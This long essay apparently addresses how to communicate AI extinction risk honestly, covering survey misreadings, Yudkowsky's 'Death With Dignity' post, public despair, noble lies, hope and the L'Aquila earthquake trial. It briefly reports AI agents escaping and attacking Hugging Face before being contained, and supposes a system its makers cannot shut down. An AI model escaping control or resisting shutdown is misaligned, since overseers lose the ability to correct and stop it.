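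News reports sometimes present one group's view, or one number, as the view of "the experts". Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer from a 2023 survey as the researchers' shared view, and its headline left out disempowerment, which the estimate also covered. The median could be 5% even if few researchers gave that answer, and roughly half gave a higher one. The Irish Times understated the specialists' estimate when it attributed a figure of 0.38% to superforecasters "and other experts". The specialists in that forecasting tournament had given 3%, about eight times as much.

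The London survey has been misread in the same way. Ananya Karanam, one of its authors, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But people whose greatest worry is something else can still worry about extinction. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, for example, gave a median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, even though more of them were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information (83%) than about AI causing a catastrophe (43%). In the London survey, another 4% named alignment and control as their main worry, which many forecasters would count as the same fear.

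The London team fairly objects in return that a survey asking only for a probability of extinction makes extinction look like researchers' main concern, and that it produces a number from people who may never have had one. Anyone who cites AI Impacts' 10% to show that researchers are worried ought to mention that most of them were more concerned about something else.

Anyone who asks a chatbot to settle the matter will get a false impression of agreement. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, so a chatbot's 10% isn't further evidence for the researchers' 10%.

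### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some speakers leave out the disagreement because they fear that nobody will listen to an expert who sounds unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

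Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that giving Americans both a best and a worst case for sea-level rise increased their trust in scientists. The gain disappeared when participants were also told that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm, while disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects.

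A person explaining AI risk has to convey the kinds of uncertainty that did worst in these studies, because experts disagree and nobody can put reliable limits on the risk. None of the experiments concerned human extinction, so the effect could be larger or smaller here, but it would be a mistake to tell speakers that candour has no downside. They should still be candid. Listeners who trust a speaker because they think all experts agree have been misled, and they may feel cheated when another expert contradicts the speaker. Explaining why the experts disagree should at least make the disagreement look less like incompetence.

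### The climate panel's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, requires its reports to use fixed meanings for words about probability. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

But readers don't know these definitions or don't apply them. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the authors meant. On average, readers' answers were too close to 50%, so "very likely" sounded less likely than the panel intended and "very unlikely" sounded more likely. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

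Without those numbers, the scale would work badly for grim AI forecasts. A 10% chance of extinction counts as "unlikely" and just qualifies as "very unlikely". A listener could reasonably take either term to mean they can stop thinking about it.

The panel's separate scale for confidence is more useful. Authors rate how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, independently of how probable the event is. They report low-confidence findings mainly in areas of major concern, and explain why. Human extinction from AI would be such an area. But in ordinary speech, "I have low confidence that AI will kill us" sounds like a prediction that it won't. Communicators can more safely say that the evidence is thin and experts disagree, and then give the range of estimates.

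### A paragraph for a general reader

A journalist or teacher could put it like this:

Experts disagree widely about whether AI could end humanity, and nobody can calculate the odds. In late 2024 a research group surveyed people who publish AI research. About half of those who replied put the chance of extinction, or of humans permanently losing power over their future, at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 1% or less. Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, so we don't know what most of them think. In an earlier study, people with good records of predicting world events put the chance that AI would wipe us out by 2100 at less than 0.5%, but they also expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Experts disagree mostly about how soon machines will outperform people, whether engineers can control them, and whether governments would step in after a serious accident. They would have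 less reason to worry if engineers learned to read reliably what an AI system is aiming for, and more if a system escaped and its makers couldn't shut it down.

Of the reasons experts disagree, the speed of progress has the best evidence behind it. The institute's panel estimated that the risk was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so.

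Forecasts would be more useful if experts said in advance what evidence would change their estimates. After the Hugging Face attack, worried people could point to the escape, and sceptics could point out that the damage was limited and that OpenAI moved to contain the agents. If both had said beforehand what kind of escape would change their estimates, the public could have learned more from the incident.

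A radio presenter with ten seconds might only have time to say, "Half the AI researchers who answered one survey put the risk at 10% or more, but a quarter put it at 1% or less, and most of those invited didn't answer."

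## Speaking publicly of despair

A person who expects disaster may also have lost hope of preventing it, and has to decide whether to say that publicly too. Few of the people who issued warnings in September 2026 said they had lost hope. Jacob Coxon was optimistic about coordination, and David Krueger felt better than he had in years. The best-known public statement of despair about AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, which announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity".

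### What Yudkowsky meant by dignity

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard to. He dismissed the best-known research efforts, including his own institute's. He thought Chris Olah's work on what happens inside AI models might at best let somebody warn managers that a system could be planning to deceive them. He expected the managers to go ahead anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and their rivals would be close behind. Since he thought survival was unattainable, he suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

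This sounds like advice to give up, but he defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so a person earns it by making survival more likely. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a scale on which every doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, so it is worth about one bit. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 67% also roughly doubles the odds and is worth the same, although it adds 17 percentage points instead of one.

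Yudkowsky joked that doubling humanity's chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%", but he was rounding. If the chance were one in a thousand, ten doublings of the odds would bring it to about 50%. He accepted that humanity would survive with enough doublings, but told readers not to set their hearts on it.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on progress if they measure it in log odds. One commenter imagined a breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, but cut Yudkowsky's only from 99% to 98%. The commenter would see ten times as much progress in percentage points, but in log odds the change would be about 1.2 bits for him and 1 bit for Yudkowsky.

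However, log odds are a poor guide to gambles. Another commenter compared a plan that gives a 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to make the chance 0.1% or 1%. The gamble is better because it averages 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising log odds would refuse it. Yudkowsky replied that dignity was a short-term guide for people whose chances were very low, and that in the long run they should maximise the probability itself.

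The new goal was meant mainly to keep people working. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by another writer, says that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. Under the new goal, even a researcher with little hope of saving the world can expect to earn a bit of dignity.

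### Why he posted it on April Fools' Day

The post was written as questions and answers, and in the last group an imaginary reader asked whether it was all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answered, before calling it a preview of what he might need to say if matters became that desperate. He had just written that people who might panic should have an easy line of retreat. He thought that those who preferred to believe AI was decades away would be happier and less disruptive if they went on believing it.

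The date therefore let him publish what he believed while letting frightened readers treat it as a joke. But this conflicts with the rest of the post, which argues against lying to keep people calm. Yudkowsky wrote that if an unexpected hope appeared, people would have no reason to trust those who had deceived them. Some commenters thought his last answer was a lie if he meant everything else. Others said a statement deceives nobody if it deliberately leaves everyone unsure. The first group had the stronger case, because the answer was meant for people who would be relieved to believe it.

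A colleague at MIRI later posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had endorsed. It said that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that the rest honestly expressed how gloomy Yudkowsky felt. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and would not require its staff to think in terms of dying with dignity. Not everyone on its research team put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had estimated the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

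Many people who heard about the post never saw this comment. In October 2025, João still wrote in *Debugging Despair ~> A bet about Satisfaction and Values* that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat to AI". João had misread the post, but its title invited that misreading. Anyone who announces despair half in jest should expect many people to hear the announcement without seeing the explanation.

### How readers responded

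One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked MIRI for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another commenter had heard from three people who spent most of a day or longer trying to stop thinking about it. A computer science student at MIT said the post had persuaded two out of three friends, the student included, not to work on AI or alignment.

Other readers took the post differently. One felt calmer and thanked Yudkowsky for being frank. Another realised that nobody had the problem under control and decided to try to solve it. A later commenter said they would not be surprised if most people who entered the field in the year after the post had done so mainly because of it.

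These comments show that the same expression of despair can drive some people out of a field and bring others in. They can't show how a typical reader reacted, since the people it hurt most may have closed the page without commenting. Kim Witte's model of fear appeals may explain the different reactions. A programmer who thinks she could learn alignment research has something to do about the threat, but a reader without those skills does not.

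The students may also have given Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. Someone replied that many people in the field, including a plurality of those with meaningful experience of AI, disagreed with his basic outlook and thought he was wildly overconfident. The students had treated his view as the field's, although even researchers at his own institute disagreed about the odds.

### Playing to your outs

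Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's goal of raising the log odds of survival but found the phrase "die with dignity" demotivating. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. To him it suggested a peaceful patient who has stopped fighting, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted people to do.

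Ladish took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plan as if one of them will turn up. The player knows that defeat is likely but stays alert until the end. Ladish thought this called for the same actions as dying with dignity, but in a different frame of mind. Thinking about a wonderful future gave him a reason to get up in the morning, and he could do so without pretending that such a future was probable.

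Commenters objected that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows every way humanity might survive. Someone could decide that a terrible plan was the only out left because they had failed to imagine the others. Ladish had already argued that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. One critic replied that it's much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment, so even a few people who misunderstood the slogan could outweigh many who were encouraged by it.

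Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people.

Despair can encourage recklessness too, because someone who thinks everyone will die anyway may feel they have nothing to lose. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that a cornered rat should always fight, and wanted to reconsider plans that people had rejected as too risky. Yudkowsky asked whether those plans would do harm if they failed. He argued that doing a terrible thing achieves nothing if everyone dies anyway. He also thought people underestimate the harm such plans do to everyone else's efforts.

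His answer is sound, but it depends on weighing consequences carefully, which a desperate person may be unable to do. A public figure who talks about hopelessness should therefore reject violence in the same statement, and say that it's wrong as well as ineffective. If ineffectiveness is the only objection, someone who thinks they have an effective plan has no reason to stop.

Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, but much less sure that his own slogan would suit other people. He also mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

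### Grief in a national magazine

Yudkowsky reached a far larger audience in March 2023, when TIME published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI models, and wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war if that was what it took to reduce the risk from such training.

The essay also described the grief Yudkowsky and his partner felt when a girl named Nina lost her first tooth and they thought she might not get the chance to grow up. His partner had written to him that she feared adding to his grief but preferred that to each of them suffering alone. He wrote that if there were a worldwide halt, they would hold each other and say a miracle had happened, because there would be a chance that "maybe Nina will live".

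The passage shows that Yudkowsky meant his forecast as a claim about real people. It was also part of his argument, because he thought politicians would agree to something so drastic only if they realised that their own children would die too. Sharing grief can be manipulative when a speaker does it instead of giving reasons, but Yudkowsky gave reasons and named a policy he thought could save Nina, which the 2022 post had not done. However, Nina will be able to read the essay, and an adult who uses a child's name in a forecast should consider how the child will feel about it.

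Yudkowsky almost did not make the request. He told a podcast interviewer the next day that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry often agreed with it. His pessimism about the public had therefore been too strong. In the POLITICO poll of September 2026, 48% of Americans wanted a pause in AI development. Someone who despairs may understand the danger well but still misjudge what other people would do to stop it.

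### Pensions and a resignation letter

Some researchers' remarks about retirement show how little future they expect. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he wasn't putting money into his retirement account, saying "I just don't expect the world to be around". In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, "if we're around".

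Remarks like these are persuasive because giving up a pension costs something, whereas anyone can say they are afraid. But Hendrycks's comment shows that the evidence is ambiguous, since people might stop saving because they expect to be dead or because they expect machines to make everyone rich. A well-paid researcher also risks less by not saving than most people would. Even someone who thinks disaster is 50% likely before they retire has, by their own estimate, an even chance of growing old and needing the money. Researchers who mention this choice in public should explain which outcome they expect and what other savings they have, since younger listeners may copy them.

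Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, expressed a vaguer despair in the resignation letter he posted on X in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he wanted to write and study poetry.

News outlets reported the letter mainly as a warning about AI, although Sharma had said that the peril did not come only from AI. He gave no probability, no mechanism, and no example that an outsider could investigate. A farewell letter to colleagues doesn't need these, but when the former head of a safety team publishes one, strangers will take it as evidence about the danger. They can't tell whether he had seen something alarming or was exhausted and wanted a different life. He could have prevented some of this confusion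 by saying whether he knew of any specific danger that the public did not.

### Candour as a policy

MIRI spent years mainly on technical research, but Soares reported in 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024, the institute announced in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it was turning towards influencing policy and public opinion. The update described candid communication as a good default and as a way to get MIRI's ideas into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

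In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI (2025) later described the change as a response to trends that increasingly pointed to disaster. The public would have learned much less from a statement that MIRI's staff were in despair.

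The colleague who had clarified Yudkowsky's 2022 post gave a good argument for candour. He said that high and low estimates of the risk are both claims about the world, so they deserve the same scrutiny. If people hold pessimists to a stricter standard, those with worrying views will censor themselves, and everyone else will think experts are calmer than they are. This is a reason not to suppress bleak forecasts, but it applies less well to moods, which aren't claims about the world in the same way.

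Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a bleak forecast, but its conditional title leaves open the possibility that nobody will build superintelligence. The book calls on governments to agree to a worldwide halt to its development, with controls on the advanced chips that developers need, and asks readers to press politicians for one. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member cited the book and its publicity as evidence that MIRI could succeed at something it had never tried.

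The book gives the public much more to do than the 2022 post did. The post told researchers to keep working without expecting to win, and had almost nothing for anybody else. Still, readers who think the book's demand is unrealistic will probably find the book as frightening as the post. Its forecast is also far more confident than most AI researchers' estimates, so a teacher or journalist who recommends the book should mention that.

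### Whether to admit to despair

The strongest reason to admit despair is that hiding it can mislead people who rely on the speaker, such as a project's donors and recruits. A research director owes them the truth about the project's prospects but doesn't have to report every dark mood. A director whose outlook changes from day to day can wait to see whether the despair lasts.

Admitting despair can also help people who already feel it. Someone who thinks the world may end can feel crazy among people who never mention it, and may be relieved to learn that a respected researcher feels the same. The reader who felt calmer after the 2022 post probably felt some of this relief. Admitting despair helps most among people who share the belief, as with Yudkowsky and his partner. In a magazine, the same words also reach people who had never thought about the danger, and who take on the grief without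 the company of others who feel it.

Despair may also make a forecast seem more credible, since few people would choose to feel it. But it is evidence only that the speaker is sincere, and many sincere people have wrongly predicted the date the world would end.

Despair carries additional risks when an authority expresses it. One commenter wrote that they accepted Yudkowsky and MIRI's view of the most likely outcome because the reasoning seemed so good. People who defer like this may adopt the speaker's hopelessness along with the estimate, without examining the reasons for either. Hopelessness is hard to argue with, but listeners can check a specific claim, such as "I don't think interpretability research will be ready in time," with other researchers.

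Moods may also spread from person to person. In a study published in 2014, Adam Kramer and colleagues altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. The effect was tiny, and people can write sadder words without feeling sadder. The posts were also about ordinary life, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people react when an expert tells them that they and their children will die.

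Despair can also help cause the disaster people expect. If capable people leave alignment research because a leading figure thinks it's hopeless, the research becomes less likely to succeed. Political action is even more vulnerable, because most people will join a campaign only if they expect others to. Believing that the AI race can't be stopped also gives people an easy excuse to join it. Elon Musk told Joe Rogan in 2018 that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic. In 2023 he founded an AI company, though he has given other reasons for doing so.

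On the other hand, false optimism would have kept MIRI working on research it thought was failing, when it could have been talking to governments. People need to know that a plan is hopeless in order to drop it. But the claim that nothing will work needs far more evidence than the claim that one plan won't, because it covers plans nobody has thought of yet.

Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a non-religious winter gathering, criticises despair as an error of reasoning. It recalls Hal, a LessWrong contributor who wrote about his terminal illness, and argues that people should change their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence requires. By that standard, ignoring bad news is denial and falling into endless depression is an overreaction. The standard is a good test for forecasts but not for feelings, because a person can estimate the danger correctly and still be devastated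 by it.

### The existential mood

The philosopher Émile Torres has studied how ideas about human extinction have changed over the centuries. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) uses the term "existential mood" for a public mood that rests on assumed answers to questions such as whether human extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it could happen soon and whether it's inevitable in the long run.

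Torres traces one such mood to the 1850s, when physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable. In 1903 Bertrand Russell wrote that all human achievement was destined to be buried in the ruins of the universe. Torres says many people felt this deeply, although none would live to see it happen. So people can feel doomed by a danger that doesn't threaten them, and a strong feeling of doom is weak evidence that the danger is close.

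The essay takes its title from a political scientist's reply when Torres asked him, in about 2017, how he was doing. That was five years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only source of today's gloom. Like Sharma's letter, the reply expressed a general sense that things were going wrong. João similarly wrote of having felt despair for much of life, without an apocalyptic AI to cause it.

People who hear a grim forecast may already feel despair, and a speaker who talks only about lost hope can deepen it without giving any reasons. Listeners may come away assuming that extinction is likely, close and inevitable, though the speaker argued for none of this. A speaker who thinks the danger is likely but avoidable needs to say that it is avoidable, because despairing listeners may not assume so.

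### Separating the forecast, the feeling and the advice

Someone who speaks in public about despair should separate what they think will happen from how they feel about it, and both of these from how they think other people should feel. Here is a version from an imaginary researcher whom an interviewer has asked whether she has any hope:

"I think it's more likely than not that we'll lose control of AI if companies carry on as they are. Many of my colleagues think the risk is much lower. I've found the last few months very hard, and some days I feel no hope, but my feelings aren't extra evidence of the risk. I still think governments could stop this, and I'm asking them to. You don't have to feel the way I do to take the risk seriously."

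If she believed that governments would fail, she should say that instead. It is harder to say whether she could then honestly offer her listeners any hope, but she would still have no reason to tell them they ought to feel as bad as she does.

Advice about feelings is the hardest part to justify because people differ so much. The MIRI colleague who explained the 2022 post also told readers to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. Yudkowsky was more prescriptive, telling readers not to run through the streets wailing about doom and to have any breakdown in private or with a trusted friend. He reasoned that public displays make people associate the belief with those who can't control their emotions. Turning to a trusted friend is a good idea, but he treats distress as a public relations problem. People who are struggling should be able to say so without worrying about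 whether they make the argument look bad.

Speakers may also be too upset to separate their forecast from their feelings. They can talk to friends first and publish later, since a post will stay online long after their mood has changed.

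## Offering hope without deceiving

People who expect disaster may want to give an audience some hope, and may even be tempted to sound more hopeful than they are so that listeners can sleep at night and keep trying. Philosophers have argued about such well-meant deception for more than two thousand years.

### Lying for people's own good

A noble lie is a falsehood told for the good of the people it deceives. The idea comes from Plato's *The Republic*, in which Socrates plans an ideal city. He compares lies to medicine, which only doctors should handle, and concludes that rulers may lie to enemies or citizens for the public good. He considers it worse for a citizen to lie to the rulers than for a patient to mislead a doctor. His main example of a noble lie is a myth that people are born with gold, silver or baser metals in their souls, meant to make everyone accept their social class. In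 the translation that EdTech Books publishes, he hopes this "royal lie" will deceive even the rulers.

Socrates also wants to cut the frightening descriptions of the underworld from Homer's poems, because boys who hear them may grow up afraid of death and make poor soldiers. Similarly, someone could argue that young people will cope better with the future if nobody tells them about grim AI forecasts.

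The comparison with medicine doesn't suit AI very well. A doctor usually knows what is wrong with the patient and what the drug will do. A minister who tells the public that AI is under control can't know that calming people will help, since people who think they are safe have no reason to press for a law. An AI executive may also profit from keeping the public calm.

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a stricter rule in her 1978 book *Lying*, and her lecture *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life* (Bok, 2006) summarised the rule in three steps. People who think they need to lie for a good purpose should first look for a way to achieve it without deception. If they can't find one, they should set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, then ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons.

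Robert Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that liars easily convince themselves they are acting for a good cause, while the people they lie to hardly ever agree. Bok therefore wanted an outside judge, and advised consulting friends and colleagues as well as people with quite different commitments.

Bok sees no problem in openly defending a policy of lying to persecutors who are hunting for their victims. A policy of telling citizens that AI is safe when officials think it may kill them would be much harder to defend openly. Reasonable citizens would object that it took away their chance to vote, protest or make plans with the danger in mind. Officials also have an honest alternative, which is to describe the risk and what they are doing about it.

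### What it means to hope

Speakers who reject noble lies can still offer hope, because hoping for something doesn't require expecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes a standard account, in which people hope for an outcome if they want it and believe it is possible but not certain. Most philosophers set no minimum probability, though some think a hope is rational only if the outcome has more than a bare chance. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the good outcome is more likely than not.

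Someone whose p(doom) is 90% can hope that humanity will survive, but can't honestly claim to be optimistic. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% can be optimistic, but still can't honestly promise that everyone will be safe. Anyone whose p(doom) is below 100% can hope, but only someone who thinks the risk is negligible can honestly promise safety.

The standard account doesn't explain why some people hope so much more than others. The philosopher Adrienne Martin raised this problem in her 2014 book *How We Hope* with the example of two cancer patients, Alan and Bess. According to Erica Stonestreet's review of the book, also titled *How We Hope*, both join a trial of an experimental drug knowing that it has a 1% chance of helping them, and both want a cure equally badly. Alan says he joined to help future patients, and Bess says she joined for that slim chance.

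Martin explains this with a further element of hope, which she calls incorporation. Bess treats the 1% chance as good enough to permit hopeful activities, such as making plans or imagining her recovery, and treats her desire for a cure as a reason to do them. The evidence determines whether 1% is the correct estimate, but whether a 1% chance is good enough to act on depends on her other goals. If hope helps her cope, that is a legitimate reason to treat the chance as good enough.

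Two AI researchers who both give humanity a 1% chance could differ in the same way, and neither would be making a mistake about the odds. Anyone who wants to encourage hope can therefore suggest worthwhile things to do with a small chance without exaggerating it, but they can't show that everybody ought to feel like Bess. Stonestreet also asks what Martin would say about people who can't help hoping, by their own account, although they think their hope is unwarranted. A listener like that may need an accurate estimate more than encouragement.

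### The argument against despair

Some people despair because they think nothing they do will matter. In *Climate Change: Against Despair*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that this is usually a mistake about personal carbon emissions. She examines two beliefs that lead people to despair: that cutting their emissions would make no difference, and that they are unable to cut them.

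McKinnon borrows an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to answer the belief that cutting one's own emissions would make no difference. A victim is wired to a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which seems to raise the current too little for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim feels nothing, and with all of them on, the victim is in agony. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, because otherwise the victim would still feel nothing after the thousandth. McKinnon reasons that some individual emissions must likewise make the climate noticeably worse, and that any one person's could be among them.

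She answers people who believe they are unable to cut their emissions with the philosopher David Estlund's definition of ability, which says that a person is able to do something if trying without giving up would tend to succeed. Someone who can't bring themselves to stop taking long hot showers is therefore unwilling rather than unable. This is true even though most people are equally unwilling.

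McKinnon claims only that a person could make a difference, which is enough for hope but not for optimism. Her argument applies to some political action on AI. Suppose a legislature will pass a safety law if 100,000 people write in. If exactly 100,000 do, every letter was necessary, and if only 40,000 do, none made a difference. Nobody can know in advance how many people will write, so each writer has some reason to hope. But the argument doesn't help someone who thinks legislators would ignore any number of letters, or that other countries would build superintelligence anyway. McKinnon set aside despair about international politics to focus on what individuals can do, but many people who despair about AI are worried about the politics.

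She also uses "despair" more broadly than the standard account does, including people who think a good outcome is possible but extremely unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of dying with dignity while urging people to keep raising the odds, would probably count as despairing by her definition, but not as someone who had given up.

*In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* challenges what it describes as a broad agreement among philosophers that such despair isn't rational. Menges and Altehenger, in *The Value of Climate Despair*, argue that despair can be a particularly apt way of recognising how severe a problem is. They have a point, since a person who feels awful about a 50% chance of extinction has understood it better than one who is indifferent. People who offer hope should therefore avoid treating a listener's despair as a symptom to remove. They can correct factual errors,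 such as the belief that all experts expect extinction, and let the listener decide how to feel.

### A test for hopeful statements

Hope-based framing presents a danger mainly through what people can still do or gain. It can be honest, and Bok's rule suggests checking whether the listener would feel misled on learning what the speaker really believes. Listeners sometimes feel misled for bad reasons, so the speaker should imagine a reasonable one. Even if every word is literally true, the speaker should judge the framing by the conclusion that this listener would draw.

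Imagine a researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 30% and wants to comfort a worried audience. She considers four sentences.

A speaker who says "We still have time" may think that governments have about two years to agree on limits and that they probably won't. Her listeners are likely to hear that the danger is distant and that they can relax. She could honestly say instead, "I think governments have about two years to agree on limits, and they've barely started." This is less comforting, but it gives people something to ask for.

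"Experts are working on it" is true and almost always will be, but it can mislead, because people say it about problems they expect experts to solve. In 2022, Yudkowsky could have said it about AI alignment while believing that the experts would fail, and a listener who found this out would be right to feel cheated. A researcher who says it also needs to say how well she thinks the work is going and how many people are doing it.

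"It will be fine" is a promise the researcher doesn't believe. Somebody with a p(doom) of 5% wouldn't believe it either, since nobody would say it to a nervous flyer if one flight in twenty crashed. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million can say it as honestly as people say it about flying. The researcher could instead say, "I think we'll probably survive this," which is hopeful and matches her estimate.

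A researcher can honestly say "What we do matters" if she thinks that laws or research could change the odds. But "we" could mean humanity, her profession or the people in the room, and a student could conclude that humanity's survival depends on his choice of degree. McKinnon's argument supports a more modest claim, that a person's actions might make a difference, usually alongside those of many others. If the researcher thinks the outcome is already settled, she shouldn't make either claim.

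### Misleading people with true statements

A speaker can deceive people without saying anything false. Bok says that withholding part of the information listeners need can be as deceptive as any lie. Fullinwider gives the example of a doctor who cheerfully tells a patient that the test results will arrive tomorrow. The statement is true, but the doctor has already seen early signs that the news is bad.

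Suppose a speaker tells an anxious audience that skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, that governments now discuss AI safety, and that OpenAI moved to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. All of this is true. The audience might still feel misled if they learned that the same forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, that half the researchers in another survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and that the speaker agrees with them.

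A campaigner could mislead them just as badly in the other direction. She might mention the researchers who said 10% or more, the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but leave out the quarter of respondents who said 1% or less and the nine in ten researchers who didn't reply. Campaigners may excuse this because the public pays too little attention to the danger, but an official who wants to prevent panic can make a similar excuse. Both leave out facts that might keep the audience from reaching the conclusion they want.

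No speaker can include everything. The facts that must stay are those that would change the listener's conclusion, especially if they changed the speaker's.

Even rewording a forecast can mislead. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't. But that doesn't mean there's a 90% chance we'll be fine, since the 90% might include futures in which most people die or machines rule over humanity.

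### L'Aquila

The 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, shows what can happen when officials try to calm people. Early that year, a series of small tremors worried residents. Guido Bertolaso, who ran the country's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of its Major Risks Commission in the city for 31 March. In a wiretapped phone call that emerged during a later trial, he called the meeting a "media move" to calm the public, according to the science writer Julia Rosen (2014).

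Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a reporter that scientists had assured him the situation was good because the tremors kept releasing energy. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, calls this a common misconception about faults. When the reporter suggested that people should sit back with a glass of red wine, De Bernardinis cheerfully agreed. The clip aired on the news the day of the experts' briefing. According to The Local, he also said the tremors posed "no danger" to residents.

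On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city. ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014) reports that 309 people died and 65,000 were displaced. Local people had long made a habit of camping outdoors when the ground shook. Relatives of 29 victims said the official reassurances had persuaded those victims to stay inside their unsafe stone houses.

In 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World reports that the judge blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" participation in Bertolaso's media operation. In November 2014, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths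 but not the other 13. Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The six scientists in the L'Aquila case remained free while they appealed, though people often remember them as having gone to prison for failing to predict the earthquake. Nobody could have predicted it, and the prosecutors instead accused the experts of "disastrous reassurance". One of the six, Giulio Selvaggi, told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. If so, residents were hearing "no danger" on television while an expert was showing the meeting that their city was one of the most dangerous places in the country. They would have felt misled if they had known.

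The American writer David Wolman thought the scientists' convictions were unjust and blamed the way people understand scientific advice, according to AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014). He wrote that scientists who hear "improbable" remember that rare events happen, while other people think it means this one won't. That may explain why residents misunderstood the experts, but it doesn't excuse De Bernardinis, who ruled out even a rare event by saying there was "no danger".

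An honest official could have told residents that small tremors usually pass without a large earthquake, that these might be an exception, and that anyone who normally slept outside after tremors should do so. That message would have been calm and might have saved lives.

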